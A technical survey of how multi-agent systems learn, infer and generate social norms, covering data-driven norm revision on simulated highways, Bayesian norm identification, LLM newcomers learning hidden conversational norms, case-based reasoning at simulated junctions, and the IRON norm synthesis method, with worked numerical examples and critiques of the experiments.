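The main objection to learning norms from labelled behaviour is that a norm can classify the records well even if what it prohibits doesn't cause journeys to go badly. Suppose 100 of 200 recorded journeys ended in a collision, and the wipers were on in 80 of those journeys and in 10 of the safe ones. A ban on wipers would correctly prohibit 80 bad journeys and allow 90 good ones, for an accuracy of 85%. DDNR would choose this ban over a speed limit that prohibits 60 of the bad journeys and 20 of the good ones, because the speed limit would be only 70% accurate.

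The real cause is rain, which makes roads slippery and also makes drivers turn on their wipers. The ban does nothing about the rain, and drivers who obey it can't see where they are going.

Choosing the most accurate norm gives some protection against coincidences. Dell'Anna and colleagues describe a truck journey that is recorded ten times, nine times with a good label and once with a bad one because of a traffic jam. A norm that prohibits this journey is right once and wrong nine times, so it scores poorly. But the wipers are on in most of the collisions, so more data of the same kind would only confirm the pattern. Holding back a quarter of the journeys for testing wouldn't expose the mistake either, because it also rains during those journeys.

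The Bayesian network can be misled in a similar way. A driver stuck in a jam obeys every speed limit, so the data may show that obedient drivers arrive late. A method that treated the lateness as an effect of obeying the limit would cut the fine, although the limit did not cause the jam.

There are three main replies to the objection, and each has had at most a partial test.

DDNR restricts what norms may mention by taking separate lists of properties for the condition, the prohibited state and the deadline. If wipers are not on the list for prohibited states, DDNR can't propose a ban on using them. They could still be useful in a condition. For example, "when the wipers are on, do not exceed 80 km/h" is a sensible rule for wet weather, although drivers could evade it by turning off their wipers. Inductive logic programming has a similar device, called *mode declarations*, which specify what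 may appear in each part of a rule.

Both the highway experiment and the file-sharing study restricted norms in this way, but mainly to keep the search manageable. Neither measured whether the restrictions keep out harmful norms. The designer also has to know roughly what causes what before writing the lists, although the data was supposed to reveal part of this. A short list can still allow strange rules. In the highway experiment, a prohibited state could include the type of vehicle, so DDNR's search could include a norm against exceeding 70 km/h or being a truck.

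**A person could review the proposals.** Anyone who drives would reject a ban on wipers. The file-sharing study gives this reply some support, because inspecting the consequences of the first proposal revealed the unwanted violations. But the researchers prepared that one small example themselves, and the designer already knew what the rules were supposed to do. Review is harder when the link between a rule and its effect is less familiar. For example, a traffic engineer shown a new minimum distance for trucks between the 3rd and 6th kilometres may not know whether it would reduce emissions.

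The most direct of the three checks is to collect fresh data after the norm takes effect. If the ban on wipers comes into force and collisions rise, the designer has good reason to withdraw it. On a real road, however, people would be hurt before the evidence was available. A simulation avoids that if it models rain and visibility accurately enough. The sanction-revising method of 2020 has been tested this way in a traffic simulator, but DDNR has not. Its 59% accuracy on new journeys was measured on traffic with no norm in force, so we can't tell from it what effect the revised norms would have.

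Even a rise in collisions could have another cause, such as a wetter winter. Comparing similar periods or roads under different norms would be more informative, and Dell'Anna and colleagues suggest collecting data under several norms, or under none. Each of the 100 simulations in their experiment had a randomly chosen norm in force, so comparing the share of good journeys under strict and loose limits could have shown how the limits themselves affected traffic. But DDNR revised each norm using only the records from the simulation where that norm was in force.

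## Inferring the norms a community already has

DDNR and inductive logic programming depend on someone outside the community to judge its behaviour. A newcomer trying to identify a community's norms usually has no such judge.

### Looking at what comes before a sanction

*Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies* (Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues, 2013) describes a visitor to a park in the online world Second Life who wants a drink from a fountain but doesn't know what to do with the cup afterwards. She may be allowed to drop it for a cleaning robot to collect, or she may have to find a bin. Under the paper's method, her software agent waits until one visitor sanctions another, then examines what happened just before.

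The agent must therefore be able to recognise a sanction before it knows any of the norms. People can often do this. As Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues point out in *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification* (2016), someone who sees a police officer issuing a ticket knows there has been a violation, even without knowing the details.

The agent then looks for sequences of events that tend to precede sanctions, using association rule mining, a technique for finding events that often occur together. It treats these sequences as candidate norms and accepts those that pass a separate verification step. The agent keeps observing, so it can modify a norm that changes or drop one that no longer holds. Savarimuthu and colleagues demonstrated the method in a simulated park.

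Suppose the agent has seen 20 scoldings, and in 18 of them the offender had just dropped a cup. "Do not drop cups" is a good candidate for a norm, but all 18 offenders had also drunk from the fountain, so "do not drink" fits the scoldings equally well. To rule out "do not drink", the agent has to consider the visitors who drank, put their cups in a bin and were not scolded.

Obligations are harder to find this way because the offence is a failure to act. If a waiter glares at a customer who leaves without tipping, an observer won't find the offence among the events before the glare and has to notice that the tip is missing, for instance by comparing this customer with others. *Obligation Norm Identification in Agent Societies* (2010) adapts association rule mining to obligations, and an agent in a simulated restaurant used the method to identify the tipping norm.

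### Using obedience as evidence too

Methods that start from sanctions have little evidence to use in a community where nearly everyone obeys. Cranefield and colleagues describe an earlier method, by Nir Oren and Felipe Meneguzzi, that instead looks for states that agents always avoid, which may be prohibited, and states that they always reach, which may be obligatory. In its simplest form, this method assumes that nobody ever breaks a norm. Oren and Meneguzzi suggested a version that allows for violations, but it needs too much memory to be practical.

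Cranefield and colleagues use both kinds of evidence. In their model, agents move between the nodes of a graph, following plans that the observer knows at least roughly. The observer considers every norm of a few simple forms, such as "never visit this node" or "after this node, go straight to that one". For each candidate, it asks how likely the observed behaviour would be if the norm existed and how likely it would be if there were no norms at all. Bayes' theorem then gives

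odds after the observation = odds before it × (likelihood if the norm exists ÷ likelihood if there are no norms).

The observer works with odds because the candidate norms overlap. Suppose an agent going from a to d must pass through either b or c. Then "after a, do not go to b" and "after a, go to c" have the same effect, so they are not mutually exclusive and their probabilities need not add up to one. The observer can still compute the odds of each against "no norms", but it cannot tell the two apart however many times it watches agents make that journey.

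### An example with numbers

Suppose an observer wants to know whether a community forbids its members to cross a certain zone, and an agent that is free to cross does so half the time. In Cranefield and colleagues' model of choice, an agent that decides to obey a norm picks at random among the plans that comply, while an agent that decides not to obey picks at random among all its plans. If crossing is forbidden and agents decide to obey nine times out of ten, an agent will cross 5% of the time, which is half of the remaining 10%.

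Each time an agent avoids the zone, the observer multiplies the odds of a norm by 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. If the odds start at 1 to 99, five avoidances raise the probability of a norm from 1% to about 20%, and ten raise it to about 86%.

A crossing multiplies the odds that crossing is forbidden by 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, but the reaction to it also changes the odds. Suppose members notice half of all violations and scold 60% of the offenders they notice, so that 30% of forbidden crossings lead to a scolding. If crossing is allowed, 1% of crossings still lead to a scolding, because agents sometimes scold others for reasons of their own. A scolding then multiplies the odds by 30, and the absence of one multiplies them by about 0.7.

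| What the observer has seen | Odds of a norm | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.01 | 1% |
| 5 avoidances | 0.25 | 20% |
| 10 avoidances | 6.2 | 86% |
| 10 avoidances, then a crossing without a scolding | 0.44 | 30% |
| 10 avoidances, then a crossing with a scolding | 19 | 95% |

A punished violation can therefore strengthen the evidence for a norm. A method that used only obedience as evidence would count the crossing against the norm, and one that used only sanctions would get no evidence from the ten avoidances.

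Cranefield and colleagues found in experiments that an agent could comply with the norms after observing others relatively few times, and that their method outperformed existing ones. However, the method handles only one norm at a time, and they left combinations of norms for later work.

### Assuming that everyone shares the same norms

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, apply Bayesian inference to a richer environment. In a Markov game, several agents act at every step, their actions together change the state of the environment, and each agent collects its own rewards. They built theirs from parts of Melting Pot, a simulator developed at DeepMind. Agents earn rewards by eating apples, which grow back more slowly when few apples are left nearby or when the river is polluted. Some agent therefore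 has to clean the river, although cleaning earns no apples. Each agent has its own territory and looks like a "cleaner", a "farmer" or an "egalitarian".

Each agent assumes that the others pursue their own interests while following a shared set of norms, and that they already know those norms. The second assumption is false whenever other agents are still learning, but it means no agent has to work out what the others believe. An agent that walks around a tree full of apples in someone else's territory is giving up something it wants, which is evidence of a norm against taking those apples. Agents can learn norms this way without sanctions, and the experiments included none.

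The learner chose from 68 candidate rules, each with a starting probability of 5%. It calculated how agents would plan if a given rule were in force, compared this with what they did, and updated the rule's probability. Once a rule reached 95%, the learner followed it.

In the first experiment, one learner watched three experienced agents who followed two prohibitions and three obligations. It learned most of these five norms within 300 steps, while earlier trial-and-error methods needed millions of steps. The comparison somewhat favors the Bayesian learner, because that learner started with a model of the environment and a list of rules that included the right ones.

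The exception was a farmer's obligation to pay the cleaner in apples. The farmer had to chase the cleaner to hand over the apples and often failed, so the learner tended to conclude that no such norm existed. Its average confidence in the norm was only 0.4 after 300 steps.

The learner also accepted many rules that nobody was following. By the end it had found 83% of the real norms on average, but only 32% of the rules it accepted were real. That is roughly four real norms and nine false ones. More observation made this worse, since after the first 75 steps 47% of the accepted rules had been real. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan identify two causes:

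- Agents sometimes avoid a state without trying to. The cleaner kept the river from getting very dirty, so nobody ever moved around while it was more than 55% polluted. The learner took this as a ban on moving at such times.
- Many candidates overlap. If cleaners must clean the river when it is more than 30% polluted, they must also do so when it is more than 40% polluted. The learner updated each rule separately, so the same behaviour counted in favour of both.

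A false norm of the first kind could stop an agent from moving when it needs to. One of the second kind is mostly harmless, because an agent that follows the real norm already complies with it.

### Whether norms outlast the members who know them

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan also tested whether norms survive as a community's members change. They simulated six agents, two in each role. Three of the six knew the norms at the start. When an agent's lifespan ended, a newcomer that had the same role but didn't know the norms replaced it.

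The prohibition on picking too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps. Agents did not reliably pass on obligations even with lifespans of 600 steps, and the community eventually forgot all of them.

One reason is that everyone follows the prohibition, so a newcomer can learn it from five agents, but it can learn a cleaner's duties only from the one other cleaner. The other possible reason is that the experiment had agents draw a new selection of norms to follow every ten steps, based on how probable they thought each norm was. An agent on its way to clean the river could therefore drop the obligation halfway there, which left others with less to observe.

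In a final experiment, three learners started with no norms and watched one another. They still came to agree on rules, many of them useless, such as a ban on moving while facing east. Agents that assume shared norms exist can therefore create some by acting on their mistaken guesses.

### Language models as newcomers

Both Bayesian methods start with a list of possible norms. An agent built on a language model could in principle work without a list, since it can describe a rule in its own words. *Reading the Room*, by Andrea Wynn and colleagues, tests how well such agents learn norms that are unlikely to appear in their training data.

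A community debates difficult multiple-choice questions. Its two established members, both running GPT-5 nano, follow one of 48 hidden norms about how to write, such as using a lightning-bolt emoji, starting with the made-up word "gramblix", or writing "drendal" instead of "and". A newcomer runs on Gemma 3 4B, a smaller model that answers more questions correctly when it can read the others' reasoning. If the newcomer's last message broke the norm, the established members reply only "No response." This is a weak sanction because it shows that something was wrong but not what.

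Each run has 50 questions, with three rounds of debate on each. The newcomer mostly observes at first and takes part more often as the run goes on.

With only a memory of the last ten debates, the newcomer largely failed to follow the norms, even when the researchers used the much stronger Claude Sonnet. They then added a "normative module", a second model that edits the newcomer's messages before it sends them. They tried four designs:

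- *Direct Edit* shows the module transcripts of earlier debates and asks it to make the message consistent with them.
- *Infer + Edit* has it describe the norm first and then apply the description.
- *Contrastive* also shows it messages that led to a refusal, so that it can compare them with acceptable ones.
- *Theory of Mind* has it estimate what each established member believes the norm to be.

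All four did better than memory alone, but the results depended heavily on the model. Modules running Gemma 4 31B followed the norm 68.5% of the time on average, compared with 35.8% for Qwen3 8B and 34.5% for GPT-5 nano. Direct Edit was the best design, at 61.4%, although it has no step for identifying the norm. Infer + Edit, which has one, reached 63.3% with Gemma 4 31B but only 5.9% with Qwen3 8B.

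Norms that required a small insertion, such as a symbol or a fixed phrase, were the easiest, with an average of 60.8%. When a word had to appear an exact number of times, the average was 17.2%. (The paper's text and its table give different rates for some individual norms. For including a check mark, the figures are 79% and 54.5%.)

Some failures are hard to explain if the modules were learning rules. With Qwen3 8B, Direct Edit began its messages with "gramblix" 62% of the time when that was the norm, but followed an equivalent norm with the word "zorbax" only 1.6% of the time. Other failures may be caused by the experiment itself. The Contrastive module's editing instructions ask for plain text with no special characters, which conflicts with any norm that requires an emoji. With Qwen3 8B, this module never followed the norm of including a star emoji.

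### Copying habits along with the norm

The researchers then gave the established members habits that were not norms. For example, everyone might have to include a smiley face, while one member also happens to write in lower case. Nobody refuses to talk to a newcomer who doesn't share the habit, so the sanctions contain enough information to distinguish the habit from the norm.

The newcomers copied the habits anyway. In general, the better a module was at following the norm, the more habits it copied. Many modules copied habits more often than they followed the norm. In one run the only norm was to include a lightning bolt, but the Theory of Mind module inferred that every message also needed a star, the word "side" and the made-up word "velmish". Modules that took sanctions into account copied habits somewhat less.

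Copying could be a sensible precaution when it has no downside, so the researchers tested whether newcomers would become more selective when it had one. They limited messages to 200 words, told the newcomer and its module about the limit, and gave the established members long-winded habits such as opening with a sonnet. The newcomers did not become more selective, and most answered fewer questions correctly and followed the norm less often. With Gemma 4 31B, both measures fell by more than half. Young children, by contrast, copy fewer pointless actions when copying has a downside.

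*Reading the Room* concludes that current systems are good at mimicry but can't tell which behaviour a community enforces. The evidence is strong for the modules tested, but the best of them ran on a 31-billion-parameter model, and larger models might do better. The modules also had no way of choosing when to experiment. A newcomer could find out whether "velmish" matters by leaving it out once and seeing whether the others still reply.

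### Taste, habit and missing evidence

A Bayesian observer can make the same mistake as the language models if it is wrong about how agents behave without a norm. Suppose the zone in the earlier example is muddy, so that agents cross it only 10% of the time even when they are free to. If they obey norms as often as before, they would cross a forbidden muddy zone 1% of the time. Each avoidance then multiplies the odds of a norm by only 0.99/0.9 = 1.1, and after ten avoidances the probability of a norm is still less than 3%. An observer who doesn't know about the mud would put it at 86%.

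Ten avoidances by one agent are also weaker evidence than one avoidance by each of ten agents, because the single agent may just have a favourite route. Multiplying by 1.9 for every avoidance ignores this.

Sanctions help an observer distinguish norms from tastes, since agents rarely scold others for walking through mud. But a norm that works well produces few sanctions. With the figures used earlier, agents cross the forbidden zone 5% of the time and 30% of crossings lead to a scolding, so an observer would see about one scolding for every 67 opportunities to cross. Some communities, such as online forums whose moderators record what they remove, leave better evidence.

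A norm that applies only in rare circumstances may leave no evidence. A newcomer who has never seen a fire alarm go off can't learn from observation where everyone is supposed to gather.

### A real norm may be a bad one

Even a perfect observer would learn only which norms exist, not whether they are good. For example, it might learn that officers felt obliged to fight duels. Leibo and colleagues note that a community's shared sense of what is appropriate can stabilise bad behaviour as well as good.

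Judging whether a norm is good requires comparing its results with a system objective. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan did this by running their simulation with and without the norms. With all five in force, the agents collected more apples in total and far fewer orchards dried up. Among the individual norms, the obligations to clean the river made a large difference, while prohibitions on picking apples where few were left had little effect. Yet when the community's members changed, the prohibition on overpicking survived and the obligation to clean the river did not.

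## Reusing past cases and analogies

A community that needs a norm can learn from a similar community if there is a record of which rules that community tried and what happened. Case-based reasoning relies on such records.

The usual cycle has four steps. *From Real-World Regulations to Concrete Norms for Software Agents*, by Balke, Novais and colleagues, illustrates them with a software agent that has to buy a computing service for its owner.

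- *Retrieve.* The agent has never bought such a service, so it looks up the closest thing it has done, which is buying disk space.
- *Reuse.* It adapts the old solution. The service uses processor time, memory and disk space, so the agent adds up their separate prices and offers the total.
- *Revise.* It checks the result and finds that it offered too much, because the service costs less than its parts. Next time it should use the market price of the whole service.
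- *Retain.* It stores the corrected procedure as a new case.

The cycle depends on the assumption that similar problems have similar solutions. For norms, this means similar social situations need similar rules. The assumption is often reasonable. For example, two junctions with the same layout and traffic probably need the same priority rule. But a program has to measure similarity, and its measure may leave out features that matter for the rule.

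### Borrowing fines from a similar population

An early version of this idea came from research on electronic institutions, which are computer systems that set and enforce rules for a group of agents. *Autonomic* electronic institutions also adjust those rules themselves. In *Adaptation of Autonomic Electronic Institutions through norms and institutional agents*, Bou, López-Sánchez and Rodríguez-Aguilar proposed that such an institution should learn in two stages. It first uses a genetic algorithm to find good settings for a few typical populations. The algorithm simulates a population under several candidate settings, scores each by how well it meets the institution's goals, and combines and mutates the best ones to produce the next set. In the second stage, when the institution is running with a real population, it applies the settings it found for the most similar typical population.

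The same researchers tested the second stage in *Self-adaptation in Autonomic Electronic Institutions through Case-Based Reasoning*. Ten simulated cars drive through a junction with no signals, where drivers must follow two norms: give way to cars on their right, and give way to oncoming traffic when turning left. The institution can change the share of police it deploys and the fine for breaking each norm, which it deducts from a driver's 40 licence points. It cannot change what the norms require.

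With all the police deployed, drivers obey a norm half the time, or 90% of the time if the fine exceeds a threshold. The populations differ only in this threshold, which ranges from 0 to 14 points. The researchers used the genetic algorithm on seven populations, and the best fines it found were one to three points above each population's threshold.

They then simulated each of the seven populations under 108 combinations of fines and policing, which gave 756 cases. Each case records the settings in force, how the drivers behaved, and the best settings for that population. To compare a new situation with a stored case, the institution computes

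difference = 0.1 × (difference in settings) + 0.5 × (difference in results) + 0.4 × (difference in offence statistics)

where the results include collisions and expelled drivers. Each term averages several attributes, and the difference in an attribute is the gap between its two values divided by its range. Collisions range from 0 to 300, for example, so 60 collisions and 90 collisions differ by 0.1. (The paper calls the measure a similarity, but it is zero for identical cases.) To save time, the institution first finds the stored settings closest to its own and then looks for the best match among the cases with those settings.

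The test used 15 populations, eight of them new to the institution, with 50 runs each. The institution started with no fines. Its target was to keep collisions, offences, expulsions and police numbers low, with most of the weight on the first two. It checked its results every 2,000 time steps, or *ticks*, and if it had missed the target, it retrieved a case and applied the settings in it. The institution first met the target in the second period in 69% of runs, and in the third in another 20%. Halfway through each run, the researchers replaced the drivers with a population whose threshold was 14. The share of runs on target fell sharply, then returned to about 90% within five or six periods.

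However, the test was easy. A fine of 15 points exceeds every threshold in the experiment, so an institution that always fined drivers 15 points and deployed all its police would have had 90% obedience everywhere. It would probably have expelled more drivers, but expulsions made up only a tenth of the target. Bou and colleagues don't report how a fixed fine would have performed.

The first match was also close to a guess. With no fine in force, no driver's threshold is exceeded, so all 15 populations behave alike apart from chance, and the institution could not tell them apart until it had started fining drivers. A random choice among the seven stored solutions would have put both fines above the threshold 57% of the time, not far below the 69% success rate in the second period.

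### From a collision to a rule

Bou and colleagues' institution adjusted the fines for norms that people had written. *Using Experience to Generate New Regulations* (Morales, López-Sánchez and Esteva, 2011) describes a program that produces the norms too. It also uses a simulated junction, and it starts without any cases.

When cars collide, a traffic authority records the 6 × 6 square of cells around them at the moment of the collision and one tick earlier. Each cell is empty, contains a car, or contains a collision. The record also includes each car's heading and whether it is moving.

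The authority compares the new problem with stored ones by counting the cells that differ. It also rotates the problem by 90, 180 and 270 degrees, because a collision between a northbound and a westbound car is the same problem as one between an eastbound and a northbound car.

A solution specifies a car that should have stopped. If the best solution in the matching case has a good enough score, the authority rotates it to fit the new problem. If the score is too low, the authority tries telling another randomly chosen car to stop. If no stored case is similar enough, it creates a new case with a random solution.

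Drivers cannot see the whole square, so another component turns the solution into a norm that uses only the three cells in front of the car that has to stop. One of the resulting norms was

IF (car(p(left), h(east))) THEN obl(Stop)

where p is the other car's position, h is its heading, and obl means that the driver is obliged to do something. From the point of view of a driver facing north, there is a car ahead on the left that is about to cross the road. The norm is therefore "give way to traffic from the left", and it applies anywhere on the grid, not just where the collision happened.

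Because the authority considers only conflicts that have occurred, it avoids a long search but gives no guarantee about other conflicts.

### Effectiveness and necessity

In Morales and colleagues' system, the authority then scores its norms on two qualities. A norm is *effective* if conflicts don't arise when agents obey it, and *necessary* if conflicts do arise when agents break it. At each tick, the authority counts the cars that obeyed or broke the norm, with or without colliding, and multiplies each count by a weight. The two experiments used different weights.

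| Experiment | Obeyed, no collision | Obeyed, collision | Broke it, collision | Broke it, no collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions only | +1 | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| Collisions and traffic flow | +1 | −5 | +1 | −2 |

The sum is the norm's value for that tick. Its score is

score = P ÷ (P + N)

where P is the total of its recent positive values and N is the total size of its recent negative ones. The authority withdraws a norm whose score falls below 0.3, once it has evaluated the norm at least ten times.

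The penalty for harmless violations in the second experiment represents traffic flow. If drivers ignore an order to stop and nothing happens, the order was probably holding up traffic for no reason.

Morales and colleagues ran each experiment 100 times for 10,000 ticks, with about 25 cars on the road and drivers who broke an applicable norm 30% of the time. When only collisions mattered, the authority settled on ten norms, and the researchers counted no collisions after tick 550. But they counted only collisions that happened when drivers applied a norm, so cars that broke the norms may have kept colliding, and the result doesn't show that the junction became safe. Cars also stopped more often throughout than in the second experiment.

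When traffic flow mattered as well, the set of norms never settled. For example, one norm required drivers to stop if a car was directly ahead going the same way. Breaking it only sometimes led to a collision, so the authority kept withdrawing the norm and bringing it back. Cars stopped less often, but some counted collisions continued.

The second experiment solved a problem that the first could not. Giving way to the left prevents collisions, and so does giving way to the right, but with both norms in force two cars can each wait for the other until one of them breaks a norm. With traffic flow included in the scoring, both norms lost points until the authority withdrew one, and the other's score then rose. The authority scores each norm separately but tests them all together, so it can discover that two norms work badly in combination even if each works well alone. However, when several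 norms apply before a collision, it can't tell which was at fault and evaluates them all alike.

The weights set how many unnecessary stops are worth one collision, and they are the same for every car. Alcaraz summarises a version by Riad and Golpayegani that can make finer distinctions. It also proposes norms by case-based reasoning while the system runs, but it uses a utility function that combines the system's objectives with the agents' to decide whether to adopt them. Suppose a new norm delays each commuter by five seconds and each ambulance by a minute. A utility function could count the ambulance's delay more heavily and reject the norm, or limit it to ordinary cars.

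A designer who uses Morales and colleagues' method also has to decide in advance what counts as a conflict. *Norm Augmented Reinforcement Learning Agents With Synthesized Normative Rules* makes this point about IRON, a method developed from their work.

### Why someone has to break the norm

Only violations can show that a norm is unnecessary. If every driver obeys an order to stop and nobody collides, the order may be preventing collisions or may have no effect. Morales and colleagues point out that the fewer the violations, the longer it takes to detect an unnecessary norm.

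Suppose a norm is unnecessary, so that nobody collides whether drivers obey it or not. With the weights of the second experiment, and one car at a time, the norm's average score under the formula depends only on how often drivers break it.

| Drivers who break the norm | Positive points per 10 cars | Negative points per 10 cars | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 9 | 2 | 0.82 |
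| 30% | 7 | 6 | 0.54 |
| 60% | 4 | 12 | 0.25 |

A useless norm gets a perfect score in an obedient community but would be withdrawn in a disobedient one. At the experiment's 30% violation rate, its average score is still well above the cutoff of 0.3. The authority still withdrew some unnecessary norms, including one that told drivers to always stop. This may be because the score covers only recent ticks, so a short run of harmless violations can pull it below the cutoff.

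A designer who makes violations impossible therefore loses a source of evidence. If a device in every car enforces a limit of 70 km/h, no driver can show that 80 would have been safe, and a very heavy fine has nearly the same effect.

The violations also have to be a fair test of what happens without the norm. In Morales and colleagues' simulation they were, because drivers broke norms at random. Real drivers choose when to break them. If they ignore a stop sign only when they can see that the road is empty, nearly all their violations will be harmless, and the sign will look unnecessary even if it prevents crashes when there is traffic.

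### Stricter rules for everyone

The authority at the junction needs to know who obeyed each norm. Campos, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues tried to do without that information in *Robust regulation adaptation in multi-agent systems* (2012). In their simulation, one of 12 computers has a file that should reach the other 11 as quickly as possible. If computers send too much at once, they clog the network. One norm therefore caps the share of its bandwidth that a computer may use, and another caps how many computers it may send to at the same time.

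The best caps change as the file spreads, so three programs called assistants revise them every 50 time steps. Each assistant describes the current situation using seven numbers, such as the share of computers that have the file and the share that are waiting for it. It compares this description with a stored one using

similarity = 1 − √(Σ wᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ)² ÷ Σ wᵢ)

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the two values of attribute i and wᵢ is its weight. Cases with a similarity below 0.65 don't count as matches.

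The assistant then averages the caps from the best matches, giving more weight to cases with a higher "goodness". If one case has a bandwidth cap of 60% and a goodness of 0.9, and another has a cap of 90% and a goodness of 0.3, the assistant proposes 67.5%. If the caps in the matches differ too much, or there are no matches, the assistant uses a rule of thumb that the designer wrote. The assistants vote, and the most popular caps take effect.

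After another 50 steps, each assistant measures how far the file has spread, on a scale from the worst possible result to the best. If its proposal came from a single old case, it moves that case's goodness a tenth of the way towards the new result, so a result of 0.3 lowers a goodness of 0.8 to 0.75. Otherwise it stores a new case.

| Method | Average time to spread the file | Network cost |
|---|---|---|
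| Simplified BitTorrent | 986 | 206,592 |
| Assistants with fixed caps | 793 | 338,448 |
| Assistants with revised caps | 733 | 348,400 |

The assistants also suggest which computers should contact each other. Most of the improvement over BitTorrent, a common file-sharing protocol, appeared before the assistants revised any norms, and revising the caps reduced the time by a further 8%. The objective counted only time, and as a side effect the network cost, which measures how much data travels and how far, was 69% higher than with BitTorrent.

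Campos and colleagues then had some of the computers exceed the caps. In the worst case, this increased the time by 16% with revised caps and 24% with fixed ones. The assistants observe only how quickly the file spreads, and don't monitor violations or punish anyone. When violators clogged the network, the assistants tightened the caps for everyone, and the caps became stricter as the number of violators grew.

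The paper gives no figures for how much stricter, and Campos and colleagues warn that this may depend on how they modelled violators. Each violator exceeded a cap by a fixed percentage, so lowering the cap also restrained the violators. For example, a driver who always goes 20% over the speed limit does 120 km/h when the limit is 100. Slowing this driver to 100 requires a limit of about 83, which also holds everyone who obeys to 83. If violators ignore the limit completely, as they did in Dell'Anna and colleagues' highway experiment, lowering it slows only the drivers who were already obeying.

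Campos and colleagues defend the approach because monitoring and punishing every agent takes a lot of resources. However, the approach saves resources partly by leaving obedient agents worse off.

### Matching relations instead of features

All these programs measure similarity by comparing features one at a time. An analogy depends more on how the parts of a situation relate to one another. Consider three scenes:

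- A blue car is waiting for a parking space. A red car arrives later and takes it.
- A blue car is waiting for a parking space. A red car arrives later, and the blue car takes the space.
- A customer is waiting at a bakery counter. Another customer comes in later and takes the last loaf.

The first two scenes share nearly all their features, but someone has jumped the queue only in the first. The first and third share hardly any features, yet the same relations hold in both: one person is waiting for something, and another who came later takes it. A program that matches relations could extend a rule against queue-jumping from the car park to the bakery. A program that counts shared features would be more likely to apply the rule to the blue car in the second scene.

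Morales and colleagues' cell count has a milder form of this problem. If the same two cars collide in the same way one column further to the right, six of the 72 recorded cells differ. An unrelated car in the corner of the square also adds to the count. Rotation corrects for direction but not for position. The translation into a norm partly makes up for this, because "a car is coming from my left" describes a relation between two cars that holds wherever they are.

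A program can match relations only if its records include them. *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (Olson and Forbus, 2022) describes a suitable format for norms. The system reads English sentences such as "You should not eat on the bus" and turns each into a *norm frame*, which links a behaviour to a context, an evaluation and a prevalence. The evaluation records whether the behaviour is obligatory, optional or impermissible, and the prevalence records how often people do it. The behaviour and the context come from a large database of everyday concepts.

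Evaluation and prevalence are separate because they often don't match. Cheating is common, but few people would call it permissible. A program that stored only how often people cheat could infer that cheating is permissible, much as the language-model newcomers in *Reading the Room* treated their neighbours' habits as rules.

People may teach the system different things, so it combines their statements using Dempster–Shafer theory, a method for weighing evidence that can leave some belief unassigned. Suppose one teacher's statement assigns a belief of 0.6 to "eating here is impermissible" and leaves 0.4 unassigned. A second teacher's statement assigns 0.5 to "eating here is optional" and leaves 0.5 unassigned. The method multiplies each amount from the first teacher by each amount from the second, discards the product of the two contradictory claims (0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3), and divides each of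 the other products by their total, 0.7.

| Conclusion | Calculation | Belief |
|---|---|---|
| Impermissible | 0.6 × 0.5 ÷ 0.7 | 0.43 |
| Optional | 0.4 × 0.5 ÷ 0.7 | 0.29 |
| Undecided | 0.4 × 0.5 ÷ 0.7 | 0.29 |

The method can also assign belief to a set of answers without having to choose one. Olson and Forbus describe a child who sees someone drop peanut shells on a restaurant floor without anyone objecting. Dropping shells must be either optional or obligatory, but the child can't tell which.

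Frames like these would let a program look for a rule about buses when it has to decide how to behave on a train, because both are vehicles that strangers share. But relational matching works only with relations that someone has chosen to record. If the car park's records don't include who arrived first, no matching method can identify the queue-jumper.

### When a similar case gives the wrong rule

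The most serious mistakes happen when two situations look alike but have different causes. Suppose drivers commit the same number of offences at two junctions, at the first because the fine is too small and at the second because a tree hides the sign. If a larger fine solved the problem at the first junction, a program that compares offence statistics will recommend one for the second, where it would only punish people for not seeing the sign. Bou and colleagues' experiment could not reveal this kind of mistake because all its drivers broke norms for the same reason.

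Cases can also leave out a condition that their solution depended on. None of the seven numbers in Campos and colleagues' cases measures how many computers obey the caps. An assistant that learned among violators could therefore pass on its strict caps to an obedient community that looks similar in other ways. The resulting low goodness would correct the mistake only a tenth of the way at a time.

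Similar wording can mislead in the same way. The German Civil Code requires sellers of certain goods to supply items of "average kind and quality", and Balke and colleagues want software agents to work out what such phrases mean from earlier cases. They suggest that an agent could use cases about unsolicited goods, which fall under another section with partly similar wording. But what a buyer can expect may depend on whether they ordered the goods. The proposal is conceptual, and they report no test of it.

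Combining several good cases can also produce a bad rule. If one community drives on the left and another on the right, both rules work, but their average puts everyone in the middle of the road. Campos and colleagues' check for disagreement among the retrieved cases guards against this only when the difference exceeds a threshold the designer has set.

The general safeguard against a bad match is the revise step. Bou and colleagues left a full version of it for later work, although their institution did retrieve another case whenever it missed its target. In Morales and colleagues' method, the authority scores every norm by what happens under it, so it eventually drops a bad match. The drawback is that the method learns from collisions, both those that prompt a new norm and those that show an existing one to be ineffective or necessary. Balke and colleagues' agent could afford to overpay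 once to find out that its old case didn't fit. On a road, where a mismatch can cause a collision, the designer should first try a borrowed rule in a simulation that includes the ways the new community differs from the old one.

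## Generating norms from conflicts in a running simulation

The 2011 junction program generated its own traffic rules, but it never settled on a final set when it had to keep traffic flowing as well as prevent collisions. Over the next few years, Javier Morales and others built several successors that do settle on one. Morales, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues presented the first, IRON (Intelligent Robust On-line Norm synthesis machine), in *Automated Synthesis of Normative Systems* (2013).

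In *On-line Automated Synthesis of Compact Normative Systems*, Morales, López-Sánchez and colleagues attribute the older program's instability partly to its scoring, which combined a norm's effectiveness and necessity into one number. They also found that it generalised from too little evidence. IRON scores the two separately and requires much more evidence before it generalises. It produced sets with 30% to 70% fewer norms.

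### How IRON works

IRON starts with no norms and goes through the same steps at every tick of the simulation.

1. It looks for conflicts, using a test that the designer supplies. At a junction, a conflict is a collision.
2. If it finds a new kind of conflict, it goes back one tick and looks at what a car involved could see and what that car did. It then creates a norm against doing the same thing in the same situation, using case-based reasoning much as the 2011 program did.
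3. It announces the norm to all the cars, which may obey it or break it.
4. It updates the effectiveness of each norm that cars obeyed and the necessity of each norm that cars broke, according to whether a collision followed.
5. It withdraws a norm if either score stays below 0.2, and tries to generalise a norm if both scores stay above 0.6.

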